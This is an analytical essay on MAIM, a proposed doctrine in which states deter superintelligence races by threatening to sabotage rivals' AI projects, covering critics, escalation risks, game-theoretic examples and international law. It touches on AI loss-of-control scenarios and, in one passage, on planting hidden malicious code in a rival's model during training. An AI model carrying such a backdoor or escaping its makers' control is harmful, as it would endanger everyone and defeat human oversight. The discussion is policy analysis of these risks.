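Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that MAD is built around retaliation, whereas MAIM "represents AI preemption", and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call the parallel with MAD pedagogical and say that the argument for MAIM is based on the features of AI. They therefore give little weight to the objection that MAIM lacks a secure second strike or a reliable way to identify an attacker, since a state that disables a project in advance needs neither. They add that MAD has succeeded even though events have strained its assumptions.

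This is a good reply to critics who judge MAIM by the requirements of MAD, but it also weakens the case for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that the standoff could hold back superintelligence "much as mutual assured destruction once restrained the nuclear arms race". (The restraint was modest, since the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.) If the parallel is only a teaching aid, the absence of nuclear war is not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

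The closer precedents are attempts to keep a rival from getting the bomb, such as Russell's proposal, the American plans against China, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. None of the targets yet had nuclear weapons. MAIM is mainly about states that already have them, so we can learn little from these precedents about how such a state would respond to sabotage.

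The incentives also differ. MAD is stable when neither side gains by attacking first, while MAIM deters a state because its rivals *would* gain by attacking its project first. The parallel holds if the AI project counts as the first strike and the sabotage as the response. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this view when they argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. When Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression".

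Nobody disputes that a missile in flight is an attack, but a large training run might be a bid for total power, a commercial product, or both. Someone must persuade others that the run is an attack before sabotaging it can count as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect norms to change as national security experts come to understand it. In the terms of securitization theory, the claim that building it is a grave escalation would be a securitizing move that its audience has not yet accepted.

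MAIM threatens far less harm to people than MAD. McNamara's criterion required the ability to kill tens of millions of people, whereas an attack on a cooling system might kill no one. It would mainly hurt the project's owners and customers who relied on the same machines for ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states do not disable datacenters that only serve consumers.

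The proposal also draws on the ABM Treaty. Just as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, states would reach formal understandings not to fortify their datacenters, because even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival. A government would probably find it easier to leave machines exposed than citizens. Compliance would be harder to check, however. Satellites could detect large radars and interceptor sites, but not improvements in software security, which companies need anyway to keep out thieves.

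Governments would have to give up more under MAIM than they did under MAD. Under MAD, a government gave up a first strike that it expected to be suicidal, and kept its weapons and its economy. Under MAIM, it would have to postpone a technology that might make it much richer and stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and a 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

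This also makes "assured" refer to something different in each name. Under MAD, leaders could be nearly certain that a nuclear war would destroy their country. Leaders today have no such certainty about losing control of AI, and some may think they can avoid it. MAIM therefore needs rivals to convince each state that someone will sabotage its project.

### Does a maiming attack remove the danger?

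If the United States had carried out McNamara's threat, it would have caused the catastrophe the threat was meant to prevent, whereas a successful maiming attack would make a catastrophe less likely. This difference is the weakest point in the analogy between the doctrines and MAIM's best defence against the charge that it repeats the nuclear story.

 

The defence works well when a project is likely to escape its makers' control. If a cyberattack stops an intelligence recursion in time, it protects the attacker, the victim and everyone else, whatever the attacker's motives.

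But rivals also have reason to attack a project that its makers can control, because they fear a monopoly. Let q again be the chance that the project produces a superintelligence, and p the chance that its makers then lose control of it. The chance of loss of control is qp, and the chance of a controlled superintelligence, which might bring a monopoly, is q(1 − p). If q is 50 percent and p is 2 percent, leaving the project alone means a 1 percent chance of loss of control and a 49 percent chance of a controlled superintelligence. An attack that was certain to stop the project but had a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war would double the risk of a global catastrophe, yet a rival that dreaded a monopoly might still attack. If p were 50 percent instead, the same attack would cut the risk from 25 percent to 2 percent, and nearly everyone should welcome it.

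These numbers are only illustrative, and they rest on the assumption that a monopoly would not be a catastrophe for humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues would dispute that, since they warn that a monopoly could produce a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. The danger is real, but rivals will disagree about who would abuse such power, and each is likely to believe that it would not.

Some maiming actions would not remove the danger even if they succeeded. Stealing model weights, which is on the example ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by itself leaves the original system intact and gives a second state a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training are hard to predict even without bugs, which would help to hide covert sabotage of a training run. That unpredictability would also make it harder for the saboteur to know the result. A tampered system might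 be less capable, or just as capable and less reliable. No one has tested this on a system anywhere near superintelligence. Cutting off a datacenter's power avoids this uncertainty.

Even sabotage that works as planned mostly delays AI development, because the engineers keep their knowledge and other projects continue, perhaps including the attacker's own. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore claim only that the standoff could postpone superintelligence and prevent many loss-of-control scenarios.

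### When the threat goes beyond AI

The distinction no longer holds at the top of the escalation ladder, where states would follow existing paths of military escalation or threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest such threats as one response to a state that buries its datacenters, since rivals could make them long before the project went online.

Sinking a fleet or blacking out a port would leave a buried datacenter running, so threatening to do either is deterrence by punishment, as under MAD. Between nuclear powers, the existing escalation ladders end in nuclear war. A state that escalated this way would be using the risk of one shared catastrophe to prevent another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the connection to nuclear deterrence and say that MAIM adds a shared vulnerability to MAD without replacing it.

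If superintelligence did let a state defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, those rivals could no longer carry out the nuclear threat on the top rung. They would have to make that threat early, when they knew least about whether the project would succeed.

If datacenters remain as vulnerable as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, states may never need to go that far. However, nuclear weapons also matter on the lower rungs. Fear of escalation to nuclear war is a major reason for a government not to retaliate when another state wrecks its datacenter. The saboteur's nuclear arsenal therefore protects it from retaliation, even if it never mentions the arsenal. This protection matters least for covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

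An attack could also escalate by mistake. Lewis-Jones cites James Acton, who studies nuclear policy and concludes that non-nuclear attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces would be highly escalatory and might even start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend carefully integrating AI into military command and control. If the same datacenter supported both AI research and military command, its owner might mistake an attack on the research for the start of a war.

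Lewis-Jones also reports on a war game about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which three of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This suggests that leaders could not count on stopping at the level of escalation they had chosen. But one in five is not an estimate of the risk that attacking a datacenter would lead to nuclear war, because the game concerned a war that had already begun.

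Hendrycks and colleagues could drop the threat against non-AI assets and keep the rest of the ladder. MAIM would then be much easier to distinguish from MAD, because every threat would target the AI project itself. But states would have less leverage over a rival that could protect its datacenters, and that rival might be the one most determined to race.

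## Would the threat of sabotage stop a state from racing?

A government tempted to race will compare what it hopes to win with what it expects its rivals to do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists what a deterrent threat needs. There must be a red line, a stated threshold of conduct that would provoke a response, and no state should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it. Rivals must be able to monitor the line, explain it clearly and carry out the threat, and they must be willing to bear the consequences. The racing state's leaders must weigh costs and benefits, and the damage must outweigh what the state stands to gain.

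Abecassis thinks that MAIM falls short on several of these conditions. Other critics have focused on individual conditions, and Hendrycks and Khoja responded to most of the critics together in September 2025.

### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other's AI research closely enough. He notes that the proposal has states mainly monitor chips, computing power and datacenters. These are fairly easy to find, but progress may depend just as much on better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior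 officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

A government could misjudge a rival's AI program in either direction. It might see the rival stockpiling chips, conclude that a bid for superintelligence was under way, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might overlook a new model design and let the rival build superintelligence first.

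Rapid progress would make both mistakes more likely, since a breakthrough might pass before analysts understood it. Analysts would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites. Spying on the labs could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who learns how far a project has come may also learn how to copy it. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to plant false reports that it was behind.

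Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also point out that security at most AI labs is lax and that intelligence agencies would readily spy on a rival's AI.

MAIM does not create the problem of poor visibility, which is common to all races. But Arnold also claims that poor visibility would keep MAIM from working, and it can still do that even if every race shares it. The point about lax security is a better answer, at least while security stays lax. DeepSeek's success also weakens the case for MAIM less than it seems to. An intelligence recursion of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe would run thousands of AI researchers at once, which takes a great many chips, so a rival could probably find the building that houses them, though finding out what the chips are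 doing is much harder.

### Where the red line would fall

The clearest red line in the proposal is an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that a state that waits for a rival to deploy such systems is reacting as late as it can. If the recursion took only days or weeks, it might be over before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to respond. Both sides are relying on forecasts, since nobody has carried out a recursion.

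Even a slow recursion may have no clear beginning. Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps so small that none of them seems to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Abecassis adds that a company can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it tools. This would make it hard for a foreign government to judge a model's capabilities from a distance.

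Suppose an AI company lets its own system lead a tenth of its research in the spring and a quarter by the autumn, while people still supervise the work. This would not be an intelligence recursion, but it is hard to say when it would become one. If the term applies only when people do nothing at all, the company could let its system lead 99 percent of the research and stay below the threshold by keeping a few employees to approve the results. If the threshold is 50 percent, someone has to explain why 49 percent is acceptable.

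A rival government could see very little of this from outside. A datacenter probably looks much the same in satellite images whether its chips are being used for research or to answer customers' questions. If the company published figures, foreign analysts would have trouble checking them, and the company could stop publishing at any time. An informant among the researchers could reveal more, but the analysts would still have to persuade their leaders that one month's increase, unlike the previous month's, warranted an attack.

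Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but they have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has wanted to find out. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable" without much trouble. As a last resort, they say, a state can use a mild act of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later and more sympathetic assessment, adds the example of Russian aircraft. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

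These examples show that vague threats can work. In each of them, though, everyone can recognise the event when it happens, whether it is a blackout or a drone over a NATO country, and only the response is uncertain. With an intelligence recursion, it is also uncertain whether the event has happened. A company might sincerely believe it was far from a line that a rival government thought it had crossed months ago.

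Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters large enough for frontier AI. States would use the threat to forestall advanced AI altogether, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would use it to interrupt a project in its last stages. Chip factories and very large datacenters are far easier to monitor than the division of labour inside a company. Abecassis acknowledges that the world would wait longer for some of the other benefits of advanced AI. His lines would also be harder to justify to the public, since a government would be threatening to sabotage buildings that had so far mostly served ordinary customers because someone might later use them for something else.

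Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier lines, and they expect inspections to make finer ones possible. Abecassis finds this circular, because states need inspections to monitor the line but are supposed to obtain them by threatening whoever crosses it. He thinks states could avoid this only by threatening things unconnected with dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail. A less drastic option may be to threaten a response to any refusal to admit inspectors, since a refusal is easy to see. But the threatening state would then sometimes sabotage a harmless project whose owners only wanted to protect their trade secrets.

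### Does sabotage cost enough?

A state might still race even if its rival could see everything and the red line were perfectly clear, because it has little to lose by racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program falls to a maiming attack. A state facing that choice may as well race and hope that the attack fails.

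Abecassis thinks the racing state would often lose even less. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to the last undamaged version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of vulnerable Iranian centrifuges. AI hardware may vary in design and be spread among different operators, and its owners could switch off the power before an attack reached most of it.

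He has also watched people play through this situation in the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking, spying or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample. Players also don't risk losing real cities, which may make them more willing to continue than governments would be.

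RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives a similar picture using a more formal model. It treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, as a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but when the two states play only once, the dominant result is that each sabotages the other. Adding superweapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the game less stable. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to make states hold back, but in this model both states carry it out.

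Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced at any cost. If rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous methods, especially recursion, the state would have reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money and effort from research to protection. If it ignored repeated warnings, the rest of the world would at least know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would keep racing under these conditions.

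These are good reasons to expect a slower race, and a delay could be valuable if people used the time to make AI safer. But slowing a determined state achieves less than deterring it. Delaney uses this lower standard when he estimates the chance that MAIM will delay AI by at least six months. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will respond with attacks that set the American projects back by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The inputs are his personal judgments, so the result is no more reliable than they are. Still, it is much higher than the title of his earlier article with Wildeford might suggest.

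### An invented example

Whether the threat of sabotage would stop a state from racing depends heavily on how much the state would lose if its project were sabotaged. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a state values dominance at 100, domination by its rival at −300, losing a project to sabotage at −20, and restraint by both sides at 0. Suppose also that any race carries a 10 percent chance that humans lose control of the AI.

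A government that thinks only about its own nation might regard loss of control as another kind of defeat and value it at −300. If its rival holds back and does not interfere, racing is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−300) = 60. If the rival has a chance s of sabotaging the project before it succeeds, racing is worth 60(1 − s) − 20s, or 60 − 80s, which is negative only when s is above 0.75.

This requirement is hard to meet because the rival has to notice the project in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each of these steps has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, s is about 0.73, and the state would still race.

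If a sabotaged state loses only its project, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, racing is worth 60(1 − s). This is never less than zero, so even near-certain sabotage would not deter the state. If the state loses a further 60, the threat works once s is above 0.5, and if it loses a further 240, once s is above 0.2. A rival that cannot make sabotage more certain therefore has a reason to make it more damaging. Abecassis expects MAIM to move this way, toward threats against things other than AI, which he considers much more likely to escalate.

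Now suppose the government values loss of control at −1,000, because everyone would die. The same undisturbed race is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10, so the state has reason to hold back even if nobody threatens it. In securitization terms, the government has changed the referent object from the nation to humanity.

All of this assumes that the rival holds back. If the rival races and nobody stops it, a state that holds back gets −300 if it counts loss of control as defeat, or 0.9 × (−300) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −370 if it counts loss of control as extinction. For the case where both race, we can assume that each is equally likely to win and that the total chance of losing control is still 10 percent.

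| What the states do | Value if loss of control counts as defeat | Value if loss of control counts as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | 60 | −10 |
| The rival races alone | −300 | −370 |
| Both race | −120 | −190 |

A state that expects its rival to race is therefore better off racing too, whichever way it counts loss of control. Two rushed projects might be more dangerous than one, but even the government that feared extinction would prefer to hold back alone only if the second project raised the chance of losing control from 10 percent to more than 30 percent.

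### The Manhattan Trap

A few months before Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could avoid a race even if no one valued humanity above their own nation. They thought the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals will risk war to stop its development. An AI that strong would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Whoever controlled it would gain enormous power at home, which in the American case would probably undermine the democracy the project was meant to defend.

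They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other will. In the table above, a state is in a prisoner's dilemma if it counts loss of control as defeat, and in a trust dilemma if it counts loss of control as extinction.

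Katzke and Futerman conclude that even self-interested states face a trust dilemma, partly because they assume that states want security more than conquest. If dominance were worth 0 in the example instead of 100, racing alone would be worth −30 even to the purely national government. Its value turns positive once dominance is worth more than about 33. So whether the threat of sabotage is needed at all may depend on how much a government wants to dominate others, which its rivals can only guess.

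Katzke and Futerman also explain how a state that cares only about security could still end up racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it. This is partly an answer to Sears, who held that a threat to humanity is logically also a threat to every nation. They agree, but point out that a state may leave that threat in place because removing it would expose the nation to a more likely one.

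Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would give two rivals enough trust to hold back, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the invented example, however, the government that fears extinction needs to be about 95 percent sure. Compared with racing, holding back gains it only 10 if its rival also holds back, but loses it 180 if its rival races. Rough verification is therefore enough only if racing alone is very bad for the state that does it.

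Sabotage could make up for some of the missing trust, because the outcome for a government is the same whether its rival holds back or is stopped. A government that is 80 percent sure its rival will hold back, and that could stop the rival's project 80 percent of the time if it was wrong, can be 96 percent sure that the rival will not finish. If sabotage has only minor downsides, holding back becomes the better choice. But this reasoning applies only to the government that fears extinction. The purely national government would conclude from the same 96 percent that it could race and win, and only the fear of sabotage against its own project would stop it.

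*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a fuller model with a leader and a laggard. It sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15 percent and varies how bad the catastrophe is, how large the lead is, and how much the winner gains. Depending on these three factors, both states race, both pause, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level.

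This finding is awkward for MAIM, which is meant to stop either side from getting far ahead. If MAIM worked, the rivals would stay close, so they would stay tempted to race and the threat of sabotage would have to remain credible throughout. However, states in the model can only race or pause, and Roussel and colleagues do not say what would happen if states could also sabotage each other.

### Who deters the saboteur?

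A nuclear power hit by missiles could probably identify the attacker and strike back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could do either after an attack involving advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the racing state's choice depends on the chance that someone will wreck its project, not on who does it. The invented example supports their reply.

This reply does not answer Wildeford and Delaney's other argument, that fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States declared in an official review of nuclear policy that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while hardening the projects and hiding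 their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of a successful vague threat, the generals' warning, further weakens their case. If the warning deters attacks on the American power grid, it should also deter some maiming attacks. An attack on a power plant that supplied both a datacenter and a city might closely resemble what the generals warned against, which is another reason to give datacenters remote sites and their own power.

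A reader defending the proposal in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that threatening all-out retaliation could protect a project much as fortifying it would. The reader called this "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilizing.

A saboteur can avoid retaliation by staying hidden, but the victim then learns less from the attack. If engineers blame a failed training run on a software bug, their government learns nothing about where its rival's red line is. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to serve as a warning, which works only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and has some idea of the reason.

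Delaney mentions one option that might avoid some of this difficulty. China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might be afraid to use the model for sensitive military work, which would make a decisive advantage harder to achieve. A bluff would damage nothing and give less cause for retaliation. But it might not work for long, because the Americans could investigate and retrain the model.

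### The danger of attacking too early

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry more that a state would carry out the threat too soon than that no state would carry it out. Mazarr restates their case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence about a rival's AI will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war and that there is no obvious threshold for when to start one. Each side would study the other with something close to paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how a state that thinks its rival is about to attack has a reason to attack first, and how the rival, knowing this, could have more reason to do the same.

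Even a government that reasoned without error would attack many harmless projects. Suppose, using the same invented values, that domination by a rival is worth −300 and an attack is worth −30 to the attacker, including the risk of war. If the attack were certain to work, the government would attack any project with more than a 10 percent chance of bringing domination. About nine in ten projects just above that threshold would be harmless. If an attack were worth −150 instead, the government would attack only when the chance was above 50 percent.

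Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to be easy and unlikely to escalate, because a threat is more credible when a state can carry it out with little effort or risk. But a state will also launch such an attack on weaker evidence. A mistaken attack would do less harm if it only shut down some computers for a week. In the worst case, a state launches an attack on weak evidence because it wrongly expects the consequences to be small.

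*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND report, offers a little evidence on how officials and experts might behave under this pressure. It describes exercises in which participants discussed how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that the first country to get it would have an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Securitization theory would lead us to expect this, although a discussion exercise shows only what people recommend when nothing is at stake.

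Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for escalation, which they write is unavoidable if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreed escalation ladder would give frightened governments options short of war.

Whether this is a good answer depends on what governments would do if nobody had proposed MAIM. Mazarr doubts that they would attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so neither side would ever face sudden and total defeat. He thinks American and Chinese officials have shared this view so far. If he is right, a doctrine of sabotage would lead states to fear a sudden defeat that will not come. If a recursion would work as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, governments will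 be frightened anyway and would benefit from having agreed on some limits in advance.

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, watch China's progress closely, and hide, disperse and harden its own systems against attack. Mueller, another of the three RAND critics, has since proposed a related plan with his colleague Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They also want to make the AI industry more resilient, and they draw inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

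Both plans recommend the hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid. This seems sensible if power from AI builds up slowly, because a state gains little by striking first at a project that would survive the attack. If one state could pull far ahead within months, hardening would protect the project its rivals most feared, giving them a strong reason to attack before the hardening was finished.

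## Does the threat restrain every state or favour the strongest?

Rehman and his colleagues argue that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of total dominance is what deserves that description, and that a state threatening to sabotage it is defending itself and trying to keep some balance of power.

A threat of sabotage is coercive in the usual sense, since one state tells another to stop its project or lose it. Building a superintelligence makes no demand on anyone, although its owner might make demands later. But coercion is not always wrong, and few people object when a country threatens to fire on an invading army. The argument that threatening sabotage is self-defence therefore depends on whether building superintelligence is enough like invading. And if only two or three states can make such a threat, a right of self-defence does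 little for the rest.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, but lets them defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance can be considered an act of war, but an armed attack is a narrower category, and a training run that has harmed nobody is hard to describe as one.

States disagree about whether they must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Those that think they need not wait often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence so urgent that it left no time to deliberate. Many governments accept preemptive force on roughly those terms, while others think the UN Charter rules it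 out.

Preventive force has far fewer defenders than force against an imminent attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack, but held that a state facing a more distant danger must take its case to the Security Council, because letting one state act alone would mean letting every state do so.

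A government that relies on MAIM has a stronger legal case as its rival gets closer to superintelligence, but less chance of stopping the rival in time. The early red lines that Abecassis recommends would be the hardest to defend in law. American and British officials have argued for a looser standard of imminence, in which one factor is whether the threatened state will get another chance to act. An intelligence recursion might meet that standard, but many governments do not accept that standard.

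Most actions on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder do not count as force. International law hardly restricts peacetime espionage, but quietly slowing a training run may violate the victim's sovereignty even if it does not count as force. A state may respond to another state's unlawful act with peaceful measures that would otherwise be illegal, but no treaty prohibits building a superintelligence. Physical damage is more serious. In 2013, a group of lawyers working with a NATO-affiliated cyber centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, though they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

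The International Court of Justice concluded in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, a state may not declare itself ready to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other's AI projects to be common knowledge, and their escalation ladder includes missile strikes. This openness is meant to keep MAIM stable, but it also makes MAIM easier to challenge in law.

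Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They could be right, since the rules on force have changed before when powerful states behaved differently and others went along. But some states would be more able to use the new rule than others, and some would be more exposed to it. The Security Council could authorise force against a dangerous AI project in most countries, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against their own projects.

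### The warning to Washington

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a destabilizing project is American, which is a good answer to the suspicion that they designed MAIM for America's benefit. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the US government using its emergency powers over industry to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where leading researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, would try to build a superintelligence. They write that the plan assumes rivals would accept lasting inferiority or everyone's death rather than act to prevent it.

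Their paper lays out the possible outcomes as a tree. China first either maims the project or leaves it alone. If China leaves it alone, one of the two countries pulls ahead and begins a recursion, which it may or may not control. An uncontrolled recursion ends in "omnicide", the death of everyone, whichever country began it. A controlled one may produce a superweapon that the winner uses to crush the loser. The other paths end in escalation. On one of these, the Americans keep control but get no superweapon. The balance of power hardly shifts, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

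The caption calls extreme escalation the typical outcome, but the tree has no probabilities. Some invented ones show how much that claim depends on how often China maims the project. Suppose China does so half the time. Otherwise, the United States pulls ahead 80 percent of the time, and whoever is ahead controls the recursion 90 percent of the time. A controlled American recursion produces a superweapon half the time, and a controlled Chinese one always means American defeat. The project then has a 68 percent chance of ending in escalation, an 18 percent chance of American dominance, a 9 percent chance of American defeat and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If China maims the project only a tenth of the time, the chance of escalation falls to about 42 percent, while the chance of American dominance rises to about 32 percent and the chance that everyone dies rises to 9 percent.

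The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the tree too pessimistic. He thinks it is far from obvious that China would take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war before anyone had built one, and he argues that a successful strike need not lead to escalation. The term "escalation" is also broad here, covering both a diplomatic crisis over a failed project and whatever follows an attack.

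The original Manhattan Project partly supports his doubts. Soviet spies infiltrated it, and Moscow used what they learned to build its own bomb. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union did not try to sabotage the American project, and it tolerated an American monopoly for four years. (The two countries were allies until 1945, and the Soviet Union could hardly have bombed New Mexico.) China might also decide that stealing from a new Manhattan Project was more useful than sabotaging it.

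Even so, the warning is meant to keep the country with the strongest AI industry from using its lead in the most decisive way. Another diagram in the paper shows that a bid for dominance by either the United States or China would upset the balance. The restraint might also come from several rivals at once. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival thinks the risk unacceptable, so the most worried of the capable states would in effect set the limit. If three rivals each had an independent 40 percent chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 78 percent. In the earlier invented example, this would be barely enough to deter even the government that thought only of its own nation.

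### The case that it favours the strong

In their Time essay, Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage", prevent escalation and restrict rivals' ambitions. The warnings they call for are American warnings about other countries' projects. Both are hard to reconcile with a balance in which no state may gain the upper hand. But they were writing for Americans and wanted to prompt action. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action". People trying to persuade Washington will naturally mention what it gains, so the wording is weak evidence about how MAIM would work in practice.

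The measures that accompany deterrence are better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues direct their chip controls mainly at rogue actors, but they also criticise people who would sell AI chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues also think computing power mainly determines how capable an AI is, and they report a correlation of more than 95 percent between computing power and performance on standard benchmarks. If they are right, a country that can deny chips to a rival can hold that rival back without sabotage.

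The competitiveness program could also widen the gap. Mazarr interprets this part of the strategy as ensuring that others do not reach superintelligence first. The measures the paper lists are more modest, but a state that carried them out well would grow stronger without crossing a red line.

Deterrence alone would help the country that is behind more than the leader. Suppose the leader stops just short of a recursion with a six-month lead. If its rival continues at the old pace, it catches up in six months. If chip controls halve the rival's pace, catching up takes a year, and if the controls get stricter over time, the rival might never catch up. China might therefore accept the red line but still object strongly to the chip controls, while many in Washington would prefer chip controls without the red line.

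One country may also be better at sabotage than the other. In the earlier example, racing was worth 60 − 80s to a government that thought only of its own nation, where s is the chance that its rival sabotages the project in time. Suppose the United States could stop a Chinese project 90 percent of the time and China could stop an American one 60 percent of the time. Racing is then worth −12 to China and 12 to the United States, so the threat restrains China but not the United States, even though both projects are vulnerable.

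In this example, China could deter the United States by threatening a further loss of more than 20, perhaps through damage to a port or a power grid. Threats against targets other than AI would therefore tend to come from the weaker saboteur.

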